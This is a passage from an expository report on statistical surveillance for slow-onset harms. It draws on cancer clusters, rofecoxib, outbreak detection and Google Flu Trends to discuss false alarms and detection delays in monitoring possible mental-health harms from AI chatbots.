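Cancer is a slow-onset disease, and US health agencies have dealt with apparent clusters of it for decades. Typically, residents notice several cases on a few streets, suspect a landfill or a factory, and call the health department. Most inquiries end with that call, but some lead to a formal investigation. *Cancer clusters in the USA* (Goodman, Naiman and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 428 such investigations from 1990 to 2011. These covered 567 suspected excesses of cancer, because some communities worried about several types.

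| Result | Number | Share of 567 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancer rate was higher than expected | 72 | 13% |
| Investigators linked the excess to a suspected exposure | 3 | 0.5% |
| Investigators found a clear cause | 1 | 0.2% |

The clear cause was asbestos. Around Charleston, South Carolina, cancer of the lining of the lungs was four times as common as expected, and 12 of the 19 patients had worked at the naval shipyard. Doctors already knew that shipyard asbestos caused this cancer. It is rare and has one dominant cause, so it is more like the thalidomide defect than like ordinary cancer.

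The other two links are weaker. Both are between childhood leukemia and polluted water or air, one in Woburn, Massachusetts, and the other in Toms River, New Jersey. The excess cases were only among boys in Woburn and only among girls in Toms River. Investigators in both places advised caution, and no study elsewhere has confirmed either finding.

Earlier efforts went no better. The CDC investigated 108 clusters between 1961 and 1982 without establishing a cause for any of them. A lack of money does not seem to be the obstacle, since states that could afford deeper investigations were no more likely to reach firm conclusions.

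One reason for the failures is that people notice the cases first and draw the boundary afterward. Epidemiologists compare this to a Texas sharpshooter who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. With enough places, cancers and age groups, some combination will look alarming. An analysis of 85 cancers by county in Minnesota produced 100,000 "clusters", of which 10,000 had at least twice the statewide rate and 1,500 were statistically significant. The usual significance test assumes that someone chose the place and the disease before seeing the data, so even some of the 72 confirmed excesses are probably due to chance.

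Vague definitions made matters worse. About half of the suspected excesses concerned "all cancers", which have many unrelated causes, and half of the reports on brain cancer named no suspected exposure. An investigation into whether "AI" is harming "mental health" in one school district would be vague in the same way.

The review is a limited guide to AI. Illinois and Texas account for 60 percent of the investigations, and several states investigated clusters without publishing reports. Most of the populations were small, so an investigation could have missed a real excess. More importantly, the investigations began with worried residents rather than with routine counts and a rule set in advance. They show how poorly a search for causes works when it starts from a cluster somebody happened to notice. Reports of chatbot psychosis often start the same way, as the Vanderbilt search did. A fair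 test of such an impression would leave out the cases that prompted it and count only new ones.

### What false alarms cost

The harm done by a false alarm depends on how people respond to it. McBride's hospital removed one sedative from its pharmacy, which would have done little harm even if he had been wrong. Bendectin's withdrawal left American women without an approved drug for nausea in pregnancy for 30 years. Putting a warning label on a chatbot would do much less harm than withdrawing the model. Withdrawal would upset attached users, as the retirement of GPT-4o did, and take away a tool that seems to help some patients.

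Investigating alarms also takes time. If each of the 520 yearly false alarms took an hour to check, one person could get through them all in a third of a working year, and a positive predictive value of one in 600 might be acceptable. If each took two months of full-time work, they would take 87 years of staff time. Agencies therefore need a quick first check that rules out most alarms, such as looking for a new clinic or a change in coding.

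Unconfirmed warnings accumulate when nobody follows them up. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* searched for later studies of 56 suspected drug reactions that researchers had found in voluntary reports. It found no studies that confirmed any of the reactions and one that contradicted one of them. Doctors who read the original papers cannot tell which of the others are real.

People also learn to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms. At Carnegie Mellon University, Joshi and colleagues tried a threshold rule on public health data and got tens of thousands of alerts a day. The reviewers stopped using the alerts and went back to browsing the data by hand, guided partly by what they had heard on the news. They then missed events, especially in small regions. They also could not tell whether uninteresting alerts meant that nothing unusual was happening or that the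 thresholds were badly set.

### Reducing false alarms

The simplest remedy is to wait for a second high count. If false alarms were independent from week to week, requiring two in a row would cut the 520 a year to about 5. The delay would be dangerous in a fast epidemic, but a few weeks matter little when a harm grows over years. Waiting reduces only the false alarms caused by chance. A new diagnostic code raises the count every week, so the alarm would persist even though nobody had been harmed.

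Checking for the same signal in a second source helps with some of these errors. A change in hospital coding would not affect a company's chat logs, and a new chatbot classifier would not affect hospital admissions, so a rise in both sources would make a real change more plausible. But the sources must not be prone to the same errors. A television program about chatbots and delusions could increase Reddit posts, calls to helplines and notes in medical records at the same time, so agreement among those three would be much weaker evidence than it seems.

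Analysts can also test a method on outcomes that the product cannot plausibly cause. A correction called empirical calibration uses these outcomes to measure how much the method exaggerates risk, then adjusts the threshold for an alarm. In the vaccine study, it brought the false-alarm rate back to its intended level, but the calibrated method missed more of the real effects. For AI, analysts might check whether heavy chatbot users appear to have more appendicitis. If they do, the comparison is biased, and a similar excess of depression would be weak evidence of harm.

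**An alarm budget** sets a limit on false alarms in advance. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* describes its use in rapid cycle analysis, a method in use for a vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus. Analysts test the data repeatedly as it accumulates. Ten such tests at the usual 5 percent level would raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19 percent. The analysts therefore fix the total chance of a false alarm at the start and assign part of it to each test, in proportion to the information collected so far. Early data allow little adjustment for differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated women, so a larger study follows.

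An agency could also allow more false alarms for some harms than for others. Suppose it tracks 1,000 weekly counts, each for a different outcome, and can investigate 20 false alarms a year. It might allot 10 of them to the 50 most serious outcomes, such as suicide and first psychotic episodes, and 10 to the remaining 950. The false-alarm rate would then be about 0.4 percent a week for each serious outcome and 0.02 percent for each of the others. The agency would be more likely to catch a serious harm, and less likely to catch a mild one, than if it treated all outcomes alike. This is a choice about values, and the agency should make it openly.

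Carnegie Mellon's solution was to rank the data instead of using a threshold. The system scores up to 5 million data points a day by how far each departs from its expected value, using a common scale so that a small county can be compared with a state. Reviewers start at the top of the list and stop when the entries no longer seem worth their time. They see related regions alongside each entry, record what kind of event it is, and can group several entries into one event, such as a rise in respiratory illness across several counties in Puerto Rico.

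In a three-month test, reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as when they browsed by hand, and about five times as fast as with a bare ranked list. The first comparison uses manual browsing because the reviewers had already abandoned the threshold alerts. The test involved a handful of reviewers, some of whom had helped design the system, and many of the events were data errors, not outbreaks. It measured only speed, and the number of outbreaks the reviewers missed is unknown because there was no list of the real outbreaks during those months.

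Ranking puts the most unusual data first, so analysts can work down the list as far as time allows, but it does not make a weak signal stronger. A system that ranks data by how far each day's counts depart from what is expected would favor sudden jumps, and a harm that adds 4 percent over a year would probably stay near the bottom of the list. For slow harms, analysts could rank the counts once a month by their cumulative excess over a fixed baseline, so that a small but steady rise would gradually move up the list.

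## How long detection takes

A small, steady rise in cases may take months to stand out, and the count can't begin to rise until people have fallen ill and someone has recorded their illnesses. The time from first exposure to a confirmed finding has five stages. The table gives order-of-magnitude estimates for an acute infection and for a slow-onset harm such as depression worsened by chatbot use.

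| Stage | Acute infection | Slow-onset harm |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to harm | Hours to weeks | Months to decades |
| Harm to recognition | Days | Years, or never |
| Recognition to report | Days | Months, if anyone reports it |
| Report to alarm | Days to weeks | Months to years |
| Alarm to confirmation | Days, with a laboratory test | Years |

Detection delay is the time from the start of a harm to the alarm, so it covers only the middle three stages. No alarm rule can shorten the time from exposure to harm. With diethylstilbestrol, that time was about two decades, during which there were no cases to count.

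When a system depends on reports, recognition is usually the longest stage in detecting a slow harm. A system that counts outcomes, such as all visits for depression, skips this stage, but it takes longer to raise an alarm because the extra cases are mixed in with the ordinary ones.

### Measured delays for outbreaks

Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, extended a 2010 study by Chan and colleagues to 347 outbreaks that the World Health Organization (WHO) had listed. They measured the time from the first known symptoms or medical visit to four milestones:

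| Milestone | Median days from start |
|---|---:|
| Discovery | 20 |
| Public communication | 32 |
| Laboratory confirmation | 36 |
| WHO report | 49 |

Chan and colleagues, whose data ended in 2009, had found a median of 23 days to discovery and 32 to public communication. Detection was improving, but more slowly than before. Over the whole period, the chance of discovering an ongoing outbreak on any given day rose by about 5.5 percent a year, and the chance of a public announcement by 2.5 percent. The median time to discovery was 27 days in Africa and 5 in the Western Pacific.

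Some delays were much longer. China reported the respiratory disease SARS to the WHO on February 11, 2003, and later acknowledged that the outbreak had begun 87 days earlier, on November 16, 2002, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*. By the time of the report, there were 300 known cases.

Health agencies now often use the 7-1-7 target, which allows 7 days to detect an outbreak, 1 day to notify the authorities and 7 days to complete the first response measures. *Strengthening Outbreak Detection in Africa to Achieve the 7-1-7 Global Framework* stresses that a detected outbreak still has to be confirmed, usually in a laboratory. The target is demanding. In the outbreaks that Kluberg and colleagues studied, which predate the target, the median time to discovery was almost three times the 7 days allowed, and the Western Pacific was the only region with a median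 under 7 days.

These figures are little help in estimating how long it takes to detect slow harms. The researchers excluded endemic diseases and non-infectious events, and could study only outbreaks that somebody eventually found. A slow harm also has no clear first day from which to count the 7 days.

Early detection can help contain an epidemic, while for a slow harm it limits the cases that build up over years. *Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference*, a study of the 2009 influenza pandemic, estimates that faster testing of samples from California could have brought the global alert forward by about a week. Even that would probably have been too late to contain the virus, which had already spread through Mexico and the United States. A slow harm that adds 1,000 cases a year would add only about 20 during a week's delay in detection, but 10,000 during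 a decade's delay.

### Estimating the reports still to come

Nowcasting corrects for the time between a case and its report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network of clinics usually receives 50 percent of its reports in the month when the harm occurs, 30 percent a month later and 20 percent two months later. At the end of April its records look like this:

| Month of harm | Reported the same month | One month later | Two months later | Total so far | Share usually in by now | Estimated final total |
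|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| January | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| February | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| March | 55 | 33 | – | 88 | 80% | 110 |
| April | 60 | – | – | 60 | 50% | 120 |

Dividing each total so far by the share of the final count that has usually arrived by that point suggests a rise to 120, even though the totals themselves fall from 100 to 60. The April estimate is the latest and the least certain. Chance typically moves a count of 60 by about 8, and dividing by one half doubles that to about 15, so the April estimate alone would not justify an alarm.

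The method assumes that people keep reporting at the same speed. If a television program prompted them to report sooner, so that 75 percent of reports arrived in the first month instead of the usual 50, 100 cases would produce 75 early reports and an estimate of 150. Long delays also make the correction larger and less reliable. For self-driving incidents, where the delay averaged 170 days, a few very late reports can change a month's total long after analysts have assessed it.

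Nowcasting is least useful for the slowest harms. Analysts learn the pattern of delays from older cases whose reports have all arrived, and for a chatbot released two years ago they have no data yet on how many reports arrive in the third year. The method also can't recover cases that nobody will ever report. Electronic records avoid some of these problems but also arrive late. Leite (2018), in a thesis on monitoring vaccine safety with British medical records, warns that delays in data availability may hinder near-real-time monitoring.

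### The shortest possible delay

Even with complete and instant data, analysts need time to tell a small rise from chance. In 1971 Gary Lorden, a statistician at the California Institute of Technology, established how quickly an alarm rule can do this. Much of Lorden's early work on the problem came from collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, as Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) recount in *Beyond boundaries*. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the result in a form that amounts to this:

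shortest average delay ≈ log(average time between false alarms) / information per observation

The logarithm is the natural one. The information, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how strongly a typical observation after the change favors "something has changed" over "nothing has changed". For counts of independent events (Poisson counts) whose average goes from *a* to *b*, it is:

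information = *b* × log(*b*/*a*) − (*b* − *a*)

Suppose an agency accepts one false alarm in ten years, or 520 weeks. The natural logarithm of 520 is 6.25. If the average weekly count rises from 100 to 105, each week provides 105 × log(1.05) − 5 = 0.123 units of information, so the detection delay is 6.25 / 0.123, or about 51 weeks.

Lorden proved that the cumulative sum achieves this limit as false alarms become very rare. When they are less rare, the formula can greatly overstate the delay for a small change. Expressions in Hadjiliadis and Poor (2007), *Detection of two-sided alternatives in a Brownian Motion model*, give a better approximation. For a shift of *m* standard deviations and an alarm threshold *x*:

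time between false alarms = 2(e^*x* − *x* − 1) / *m*²

average delay = 2(e^−*x* + *x* − 1) / *m*²

A rise from 100 to 105 is half a standard deviation. A threshold of about 4.25 then gives one false alarm in 520 weeks and detects the rise after an average of 26 weeks, half the delay the simpler formula gives.

| Change in average weekly count | Simple formula | Better approximation |
|---|---:|---:|
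| 100 to 150 | 0.6 weeks | 0.6 weeks |
| 1,000 to 1,050 | 5 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 100 to 105 | 51 weeks | 26 weeks |
| 10 to 10.5 | 509 weeks | 111 weeks |

The last three rows are all rises of 5 percent. A clinic with 10 cases a week would need about two years (111 weeks) to detect a rise that a region with 1,000 could detect in a month. The clinic's alarm would also be unconvincing, because with one false alarm every ten years, the chance of a false alarm within that time is nearly one in five. If the clinic accepted only one false alarm in a century, the average delay would grow to five years.

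Reducing false alarms delays detection less in larger series. Detecting a rise from 100 to 105 takes 26 weeks with one false alarm every ten years, and 44 weeks with one every century. Extra variation in the counts adds about as much delay. If their variance were twice that of independent events, detection would take 42 weeks even with one false alarm every ten years.

All of these figures are for a count that jumps to its new level at once. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) extended the theory to changes that develop over time, such as a new wave of a pandemic. The delay is then roughly the time until the accumulated information reaches the logarithm of the time between false alarms. With a baseline of 100 and one false alarm in ten years, the change takes about 15 weeks to detect if the average rises by 1 each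 week. If it rises by 0.1 each week, detection takes about 72 weeks, by which time the average has reached only 107.

Most of the information about a gradual rise arrives late. Halfway through those 72 weeks, analysts have only an eighth of the information they need. The slower harm also causes more extra cases before the alarm, about 260 compared with 120 for the faster one. These estimates may somewhat overstate the delays because they use the same kind of approximation as the simple formula. But they also assume that analysts know in advance how the harm will grow, which they rarely do.

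An uncertain baseline adds delay. According to *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026), when analysts know only that the normal state lies within a range, they have to measure information against the baseline in that range closest to the changed state. If the normal average could be anywhere from 98 to 102, a true rise from 100 to 105 provides only as much information as a rise from 102 to 105. This increases the estimated detection time from 51 weeks to 143 under the simple formula, and from 26 to 53 under the better approximation. If the normal average could be as high as 105, no rule could reliably detect the rise without more false alarms. Slow AI harms are likely to combine gradual growth with an uncertain baseline.

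### Rofecoxib

Researchers have repeatedly gone back to old records to ask how early they could have found the harm from rofecoxib. Merck sold this painkiller, under the name Vioxx, from May 1999 to September 2004, and more than 80 million people took it. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* describes what happened:

| Date | Months since launch | Event |
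|---|---:|---|
| June 2000 | 13 | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives a trial in which 0.5 percent of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, against 0.1 percent on an older painkiller, naproxen |
| April 2002 | 35 | The label gains a warning about heart attacks and strokes |
| September 2004 | 64 | A second trial finds a higher risk than with a placebo, and Merck withdraws the drug |

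The first trial did not settle whether rofecoxib harmed the heart, because naproxen, the comparison drug, might have protected it, and many experts preferred that explanation. Rofecoxib was on the market for 64 months, 51 of them after the FDA had received the trial's results, so the longest stage was from alarm to confirmation.

Doctors treating individual patients had little chance of noticing the cardiovascular harm from the painkiller rofecoxib. In the British records examined in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026), rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure were 74 years old on average, and 42 percent had high blood pressure. Their doctors could attribute these events to age or high blood pressure without suspecting the drug. The paper also cites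 an estimate that more than 90 percent of serious drug reactions go unreported.

The same study suggests that rofecoxib may have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. That figure comes from applying the excess in the second trial, 16 per 1,000 patients, to all 80 million users. It is probably much too high, because the trial found the higher risk only after 18 months of treatment and many people took the drug for a shorter time.

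### Counting heart attacks in Boston

Hospital admissions can raise an alarm about a drug even without data on who took it. *The Tell-Tale Heart* (Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues, 2007) applied a cumulative sum to monthly heart-attack admissions at two Boston hospitals. It used 1997 and 1998 as the baseline and set the threshold to allow one false alarm in 50 months. The sum first crossed the threshold in January 2000, eight months after rofecoxib's launch. It crossed again in November 2000 and stayed above the threshold for 48 months, until just after the drug's withdrawal.

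This result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and rofecoxib can hardly explain the whole rise. Admissions for heart attacks were 18.5 percent higher while the drug was on sale. Americans filled 25 to 27 million prescriptions for it in 2001. If each lasted a month, about 2 million people were taking it at any time. Even if all of them were over 55, they made up less than 4 percent of that age group, so doubling their risk would have added roughly 4 percent to the number of heart attacks. Celecoxib, a related and equally popular painkiller, may have added some, but much of the rise probably had another cause, such as a change in how doctors diagnosed heart attacks.

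Brownstein and colleagues argue that the return to normal after the withdrawal supports their conclusion. But the cumulative sum peaked in March 2003, 18 months before the withdrawal. The sum can decline only when counts fall below the baseline plus any allowance, so heart-attack admissions had probably been falling for some time. The researchers also checked pneumonia, appendicitis and a type of aneurysm, and found no similar pattern. That makes a general change in hospital admissions less likely, but doesn't rule out a change specific to heart attacks.

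### Sequential testing of linked records

Health plans can do better because they know both what their members take and what happens to them. *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) used old records from nine US plans to test how soon regular monitoring would have found five known drug harms. The monitoring detected four of them, 13 to 39 months after it began, and raised no alarm for two drug–illness pairs that served as negative controls. Even if detection had taken 39 months for rofecoxib, one of the drugs in the study, monitoring from its launch would have raised an alarm by August 2002, two years before the withdrawal.

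The method, the maximized sequential probability ratio test, is designed for data that analysts examine again and again. In its most common form, it compares the number of cases so far among people taking the drug, *c*, with the number expected, *e*. If *c* is larger than *e*, the evidence is:

evidence = *c* × log(*c*/*e*) − (*c* − *e*)

This measure of evidence has the same form as the information in Lorden's limit. Suppose users keep having 50 percent more heart attacks than expected and the alarm threshold is 4. With 30 heart attacks against an expected 20, the evidence is 2.2. It rises to 3.2 at 45 against 30, and to 4.3 at 60 against 40, which raises an alarm. The alarm budget for the whole monitoring period determines the threshold.

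Regulators already use this approach for vaccines. *Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events* describes a CDC-sponsored system that combined data from eight health plans every week to monitor a new meningitis vaccine for adolescents.

British records might have revealed rofecoxib's harm at a similar speed. Moslemzadeh and colleagues analyzed the data that would have been available at the end of each of the first five years after launch. In one design, they compared each patient's use of rofecoxib in the three months before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use in earlier three-month periods. This gave a statistically significant result after two years. Another design, which compared patients who had such an event with similar users who hadn't, gave a significant result after three years.

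The faster result, a risk almost four times normal, may be too high. The estimate was 1.8 times normal when the researchers used all five years of data. Sales of rofecoxib were growing at first, so patients were more likely to be taking it in later months whether or not it harmed them. Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that rising use inflates this kind of estimate.

### Linked records for AI

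Nobody holds the equivalent records for AI. A chatbot company knows how much each account is used, and a health system knows who has been ill, but neither can see both. To test for a harm as the health plans did, analysts would need five things for each person:

- dated records of use, with the product, the model version and the time spent
- dated diagnoses, prescriptions or questionnaire scores
- an identifier that lets a trusted organization match the two
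- information on age, earlier illness and other influences on health
- similar records for people who use chatbots little or not at all

The company could supply usage records only for people who agreed to have them linked to their health records. The trusted organization could then match the two sets of records and publish only totals. This would still be a large request, since even hours of use can reveal a lot about a person, but nobody would have to read the conversations.

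Detection takes longer with fewer volunteers. Suppose 100,000 heavy chatbot users volunteer, and 4 percent of them would normally receive a new diagnosis of depression each year, or 77 a week. If chatbot use raised that rate by 10 percent, a cumulative sum set to give one false alarm in ten years would detect the rise in about 11 weeks on average. With 10,000 volunteers, it would take 58 weeks. These delays are counted from when the extra diagnoses begin, and they assume that the analysts know the normal rate for people like the volunteers.

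That normal rate is hard to establish because heavy users may already have been unhappier. Comparing people with their own past partly avoids this problem, but it works best when an illness is sudden and exposure comes and goes. *Signal detection for recently approved products* tested a related method that also compares patients with themselves. The method detected all the acute reactions in the main analysis but did less well with slower ones. Depression develops slowly, so people who turned to a chatbot as their mood worsened would use it more just before their diagnosis even if it did them no harm.

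If volunteers answered the same few questions about mood every three months, analysts would learn of a decline without waiting for the person to see a doctor. They could also see whether heavier AI use came before or after the decline.

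## How well outbreak detection has performed

Health departments have run automated outbreak detection on daily data for more than twenty years. In simulations, these systems catch most large outbreaks, sometimes a day or so before doctors do, but in practice they have rarely been the first to find an outbreak. Almost all of the evidence concerns infections that spread within days or weeks, so it applies only indirectly to slow AI harms.

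### Simulated outbreaks

After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US government paid for systems that might detect a biological attack before doctors did. One, the CDC's BioSense, cost more than $75 million. *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak* (Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues, 2006) used simulations to estimate how much time such a system would save.

Researchers modeled a release of anthrax spores around Norfolk, Virginia. The model calculated how far the spores would drift, who would fall ill, when they would seek care, and whether a doctor would order a blood culture, the test that identifies anthrax. The researchers added the simulated visits to a health plan's real records of respiratory complaints. They then ran a cumulative sum on the difference between each day's count and a forecast, and repeated the exercise 1,000 times for each size of release.

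| Release | False alarms | Outbreaks detected | Average time to detection | Detected before doctors |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Large (49,000 infected) | One every 10 days | 100% | 3.1 days | 59% |
| Large (49,000 infected) | One every 40 days | 98% | 4.3 days | 28% |
| Small (15,000 infected) | One every 10 days | 94% | 3.6 days | 51% |
| Small (15,000 infected) | One every 40 days | 82% | 5.1 days | 19% |

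Doctors took 3.7 days on average to get a first positive blood culture after the large release, and 4.1 days after the small one. At the stricter setting, the system was usually slower than the doctors. Its average lead was about eight hours, counting runs in which the doctors were first as zero. At the looser setting, the lead was about a day.

Some of this success was luck, as in the King County tests. In about a tenth of the runs at the looser setting, the alarm went off on the day of the release, when hardly anyone could have been ill yet.

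The false alarms would also make a real alarm hard to believe. If an attack happened once in ten years, the looser setting would produce about 365 false alarms for each attack and the stricter one about 90. Buckeridge and colleagues note that some health departments wait a day for a second alarm before acting, which would use up the average lead. They point out that anthrax may be a worst case for these systems, because a routine test identifies it with certainty. Doctors would be slower to identify a disease without such a test.

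*A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems* (Colón-González, Lake and colleagues, 2018) describes similar simulations for England's national service, which collects data from family doctors, out-of-hours clinics, emergency departments and a telephone helpline. An outbreak counted as detected only after alarms on three days in a row. The service detected every simulated influenza pandemic. It detected them fastest in family doctors' data, with typical delays of 47 to 102 days depending on how quickly the virus spread. By then 9,000 to 14,000 people had symptoms.

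Local outbreaks were much harder to detect. When the researchers simulated a parasite in a town's drinking water, the service usually missed outbreaks that made fewer than about 1,000 people ill. Emergency-department data revealed none of the main simulated water outbreaks, because so few people with diarrhea go to an emergency department.

The researchers also looked for the slowest influenza epidemic that the service would detect half the time. Each patient in that epidemic infected only 1.09 others on average, and the service detected it from family doctors' data after 358 days, when 3,000 people had symptoms. The other three data sources could detect only faster epidemics, and 48,000 to 82,000 people had symptoms by the time of detection. This is the closest these simulations come to a slow-onset harm. The result may be optimistic, because the baseline appears to come from records without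 the epidemic and so could not rise with it.

### Results in the field

Evaluations of working systems rarely report everything needed to judge them. Some count alarms but have no list of the real outbreaks, and others have that list but don't count alarms.

| System | Alarms | Outbreaks found | Outbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, stomach illness, 2001–04 | 236 | Seasonal waves and one rise after a blackout | All 49 that the city investigated |
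| Six US health departments, more than 10 years each | Not counted | Three examples | Not counted |
| England, all syndromes, 2013–15 | 67,505 | Unknown, but 62 alarms led to an alert | Unknown |
| European emergency data, local stomach illness | Not given | 1 of 147 | 146 of 147 |
| US emergency calls, water contamination, 2008–09 | 85 | None | Unknown |

New York City's hospitals send the health department a daily list of emergency patients with their age, home postcode and main complaint. *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City* (Balter, Weiss and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 33 months of alarms about vomiting and diarrhea. Of the 98 citywide alarms, 73 came during the yearly waves of norovirus and rotavirus. The department also believed that a citywide rise in diarrhea after the blackout of August 2003 was real. Investigators did not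 link any of the 138 local alarms, each for a single hospital or neighborhood, to an outbreak.

Some of those 138 may still have been real. Patients had usually gone home by the time of the alarm, emergency doctors seldom took samples, and staff documented only 20 of the 236 investigations in writing. After a citywide alarm in February 2004, the department sent 20 sampling kits to clinics. Samples from ten children came back and four tested positive for norovirus, but the results arrived more than five weeks after the alarm.

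During the same 33 months, the department investigated 49 outbreaks of stomach illness that it had heard about in other ways, and the system had detected none of them. Its true sensitivity for such outbreaks was therefore probably below about 6 percent. In 36 of the outbreaks, few or no patients went to an emergency department. In others, patients went to hospitals outside the system, arrived over several days or weeks, or received a label such as "school incident" that the software could not classify.

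Thomas, Yoon and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Syndromic Surveillance Systems*, interviewed staff at six US health departments that had used syndromic surveillance for more than ten years. One health department had found a foodborne outbreak that would probably have gone unnoticed otherwise, after several people with stomach symptoms went to the same emergency department. Two others had detected influenza surges several days earlier than they did with their established systems. But interviewees at all six said the method was not routinely useful for early detection. They worked on these systems and had little reason to understate their value, so their judgment carries some weight.

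In England, analysts score each alarm by its size, whether it repeats and whether it also appears in other data sources. They refer the most worrying ones to a senior epidemiologist. *Machine learning to refine decision making within a syndromic surveillance service* (Lake, Colón-González and colleagues, 2019) examined 67,505 of these decisions from August 2013 to October 2015. Staff issued 62 alerts to colleagues, about one for every 1,090 alarms, or one every two weeks. They kept watching another 380 alarms. An alert means only that an epidemiologist thought the alarm might matter. Nobody knows how many of the 62 were real outbreaks, or how many outbreaks caused no alarm.

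Lake and colleagues also trained software to predict the analysts' decisions. Their simplest program selected 864 alarms, just over 1 percent of the total, including 365 of the 442 that staff had acted on. It missed eight of the 62 alerts entirely. The program would save less work than it appears to, because it used scores that analysts had already assigned. Its most informative input was whether the analyst had called in the epidemiologist.

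*The effectiveness of syndromic surveillance for the early detection of waterborne outbreaks* (Hyllestad, Amato and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 18 studies and found no clear evidence that the method works for this purpose. In the studies of past outbreaks that reported sensitivity, it was below 50 percent. Monitoring drug sales in San Francisco, for example, detected between 4 and 14 percent of outbreaks. The European study in the table used routine emergency data and detected one of 147 confirmed outbreaks.

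*Automated surveillance of 911 call data* describes a US system that monitored emergency calls for signs of contaminated water. It raised 85 alarms before its operators tightened the rule for raising them, and all 85 were false. The health officials who received the alarms decided that five a month was too many. There may have been no contamination to find, so this record can't be used to judge how well the system would detect a real case.

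### Why simulations give better results

Researchers who simulate outbreaks have to assume how many sick people will appear in the data. Hyllestad and colleagues describe a simulation of an English health helpline in which the chance of detecting a waterborne outbreak was 4 percent if one patient in 20 called and 72 percent if nine in ten did. Real outbreaks are often closer to the first case, with few patients appearing in the data. No alarm rule could have found most of New York's 49 outbreaks in emergency records, because the patients were not in those records.

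Simulations also usually count an alarm as a success, but in practice someone has to take the alarm seriously. In one New York outbreak, 150 children at a grade school fell ill, and 65 of them went to the same emergency department. That department was not yet part of the surveillance system, but a doctor there reported the outbreak the same day. Balter and colleagues later ran the hospital's records through the software and got an alarm for the school's postcode, with six cases of diarrhea where 0.2 were expected. But the excess ranked only 25th among the 138 local alarms, so staff would probably have ignored it.

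Looking at school-age children separately produced a stronger alarm, but choosing the right age group is easy once the outbreak is known. Balter and colleagues calculated that running such extra analyses every day would have added 296 alarms a year to the about 86 the city was already getting.

Studies of old data benefit from hindsight in the same way, because researchers know when the outbreak happened and can choose the source and threshold that show it best. *Syndromic surveillance systems to detect outbreaks of gastroenteritis in high-income countries* (Mutawalli, Dyda and colleagues, 2026) covers ten evaluations based on sources such as drug sales, helpline calls and web searches. Eight of the ten used only past data, and most did not report whether health officials had acted on a signal. The results also depended on the kind of outbreak. In France, pharmacy sales showed every seasonal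 epidemic about two weeks before family doctors' reports did, with no false alarms. A Canadian study found no clear link between drug sales and outbreaks of stomach illness, but many of those outbreaks were in nursing homes and similar institutions that its sales data did not cover.

### Influenza and Google Flu Trends

Influenza is easier to detect because it sends many people to doctors at once, but its indicators vary widely in accuracy and timing. Getsova and Rangelova describe a 2001 study by Wagner and colleagues that compared several indicators during an influenza epidemic. Emergency visits had the highest sensitivity (81 percent) and specificity (75 percent), but still gave a false alarm in a quarter of periods without an epidemic. Sensitivity was lowest for children referred with flu-like symptoms, at 32 percent, and specificity was lowest for sentinel reports, at 63 percent. Emergency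 visits signaled the epidemic four weeks before the laboratory benchmark, and children's visits five weeks after it.

Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008, was the best-known attempt to track influenza without any clinical data at all. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) explain the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They took 50 million common search queries and tested how closely the weekly frequency of each one matched the share of doctor visits that the CDC attributed to flu-like illness. They kept the 45 queries that together gave the best fit and added up their frequencies. The model had this form:

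logit(share of doctor visits) = *a* + *b* × logit(share of searches)

Here logit(*p*) is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which keeps the predicted share between 0 and 1. In a season not used to fit the model, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. The model's estimates were available within a day, while the CDC's reports took one or two weeks.

When a new strain of influenza caused a pandemic in the spring of 2009, Google's estimates for the first wave were far too low. Google had trained its model on ordinary winter seasons, and people searched differently during a pandemic that began in spring. Google rebuilt the model that autumn with data from the first wave.

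Google's later flu estimates were too high. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) report in *The Parable of Google Flu* that the estimates exceeded the CDC's figures in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the 2012–13 season, they were about twice as high. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

Lazer and colleagues give two main reasons for the overestimates. First, Google chose from 50 million queries to fit only 1,152 data points, so some queries were bound to match by chance or because they were also popular in winter. The original team had to discard searches about high school basketball for this reason. Second, Google kept changing its search engine. It began to suggest related searches and possible diagnoses, which probably led more people to search for flu whether or not they had it. Alarming news coverage may have contributed in 2012–13, but it cannot explain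 two years of overestimates.

The CDC's data, even when three weeks old, predicted current flu levels better than Google's estimates did. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, so the searches contained useful information. Google's mistake was to rely on searches without regularly correcting the model against clinical data. Outsiders could not easily diagnose the problem because Google never published the full list of queries.

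A company that estimates distress from chat logs has the same problem, because each new model may change how people write to the chatbot. A rise in apparent distress after an update could mean that the new model harms people, that it makes them more willing to confide, or that the old detector misclassifies the new conversations. Regularly comparing the estimates with clinic data would help show when they had drifted.

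### Tracking events that are already known

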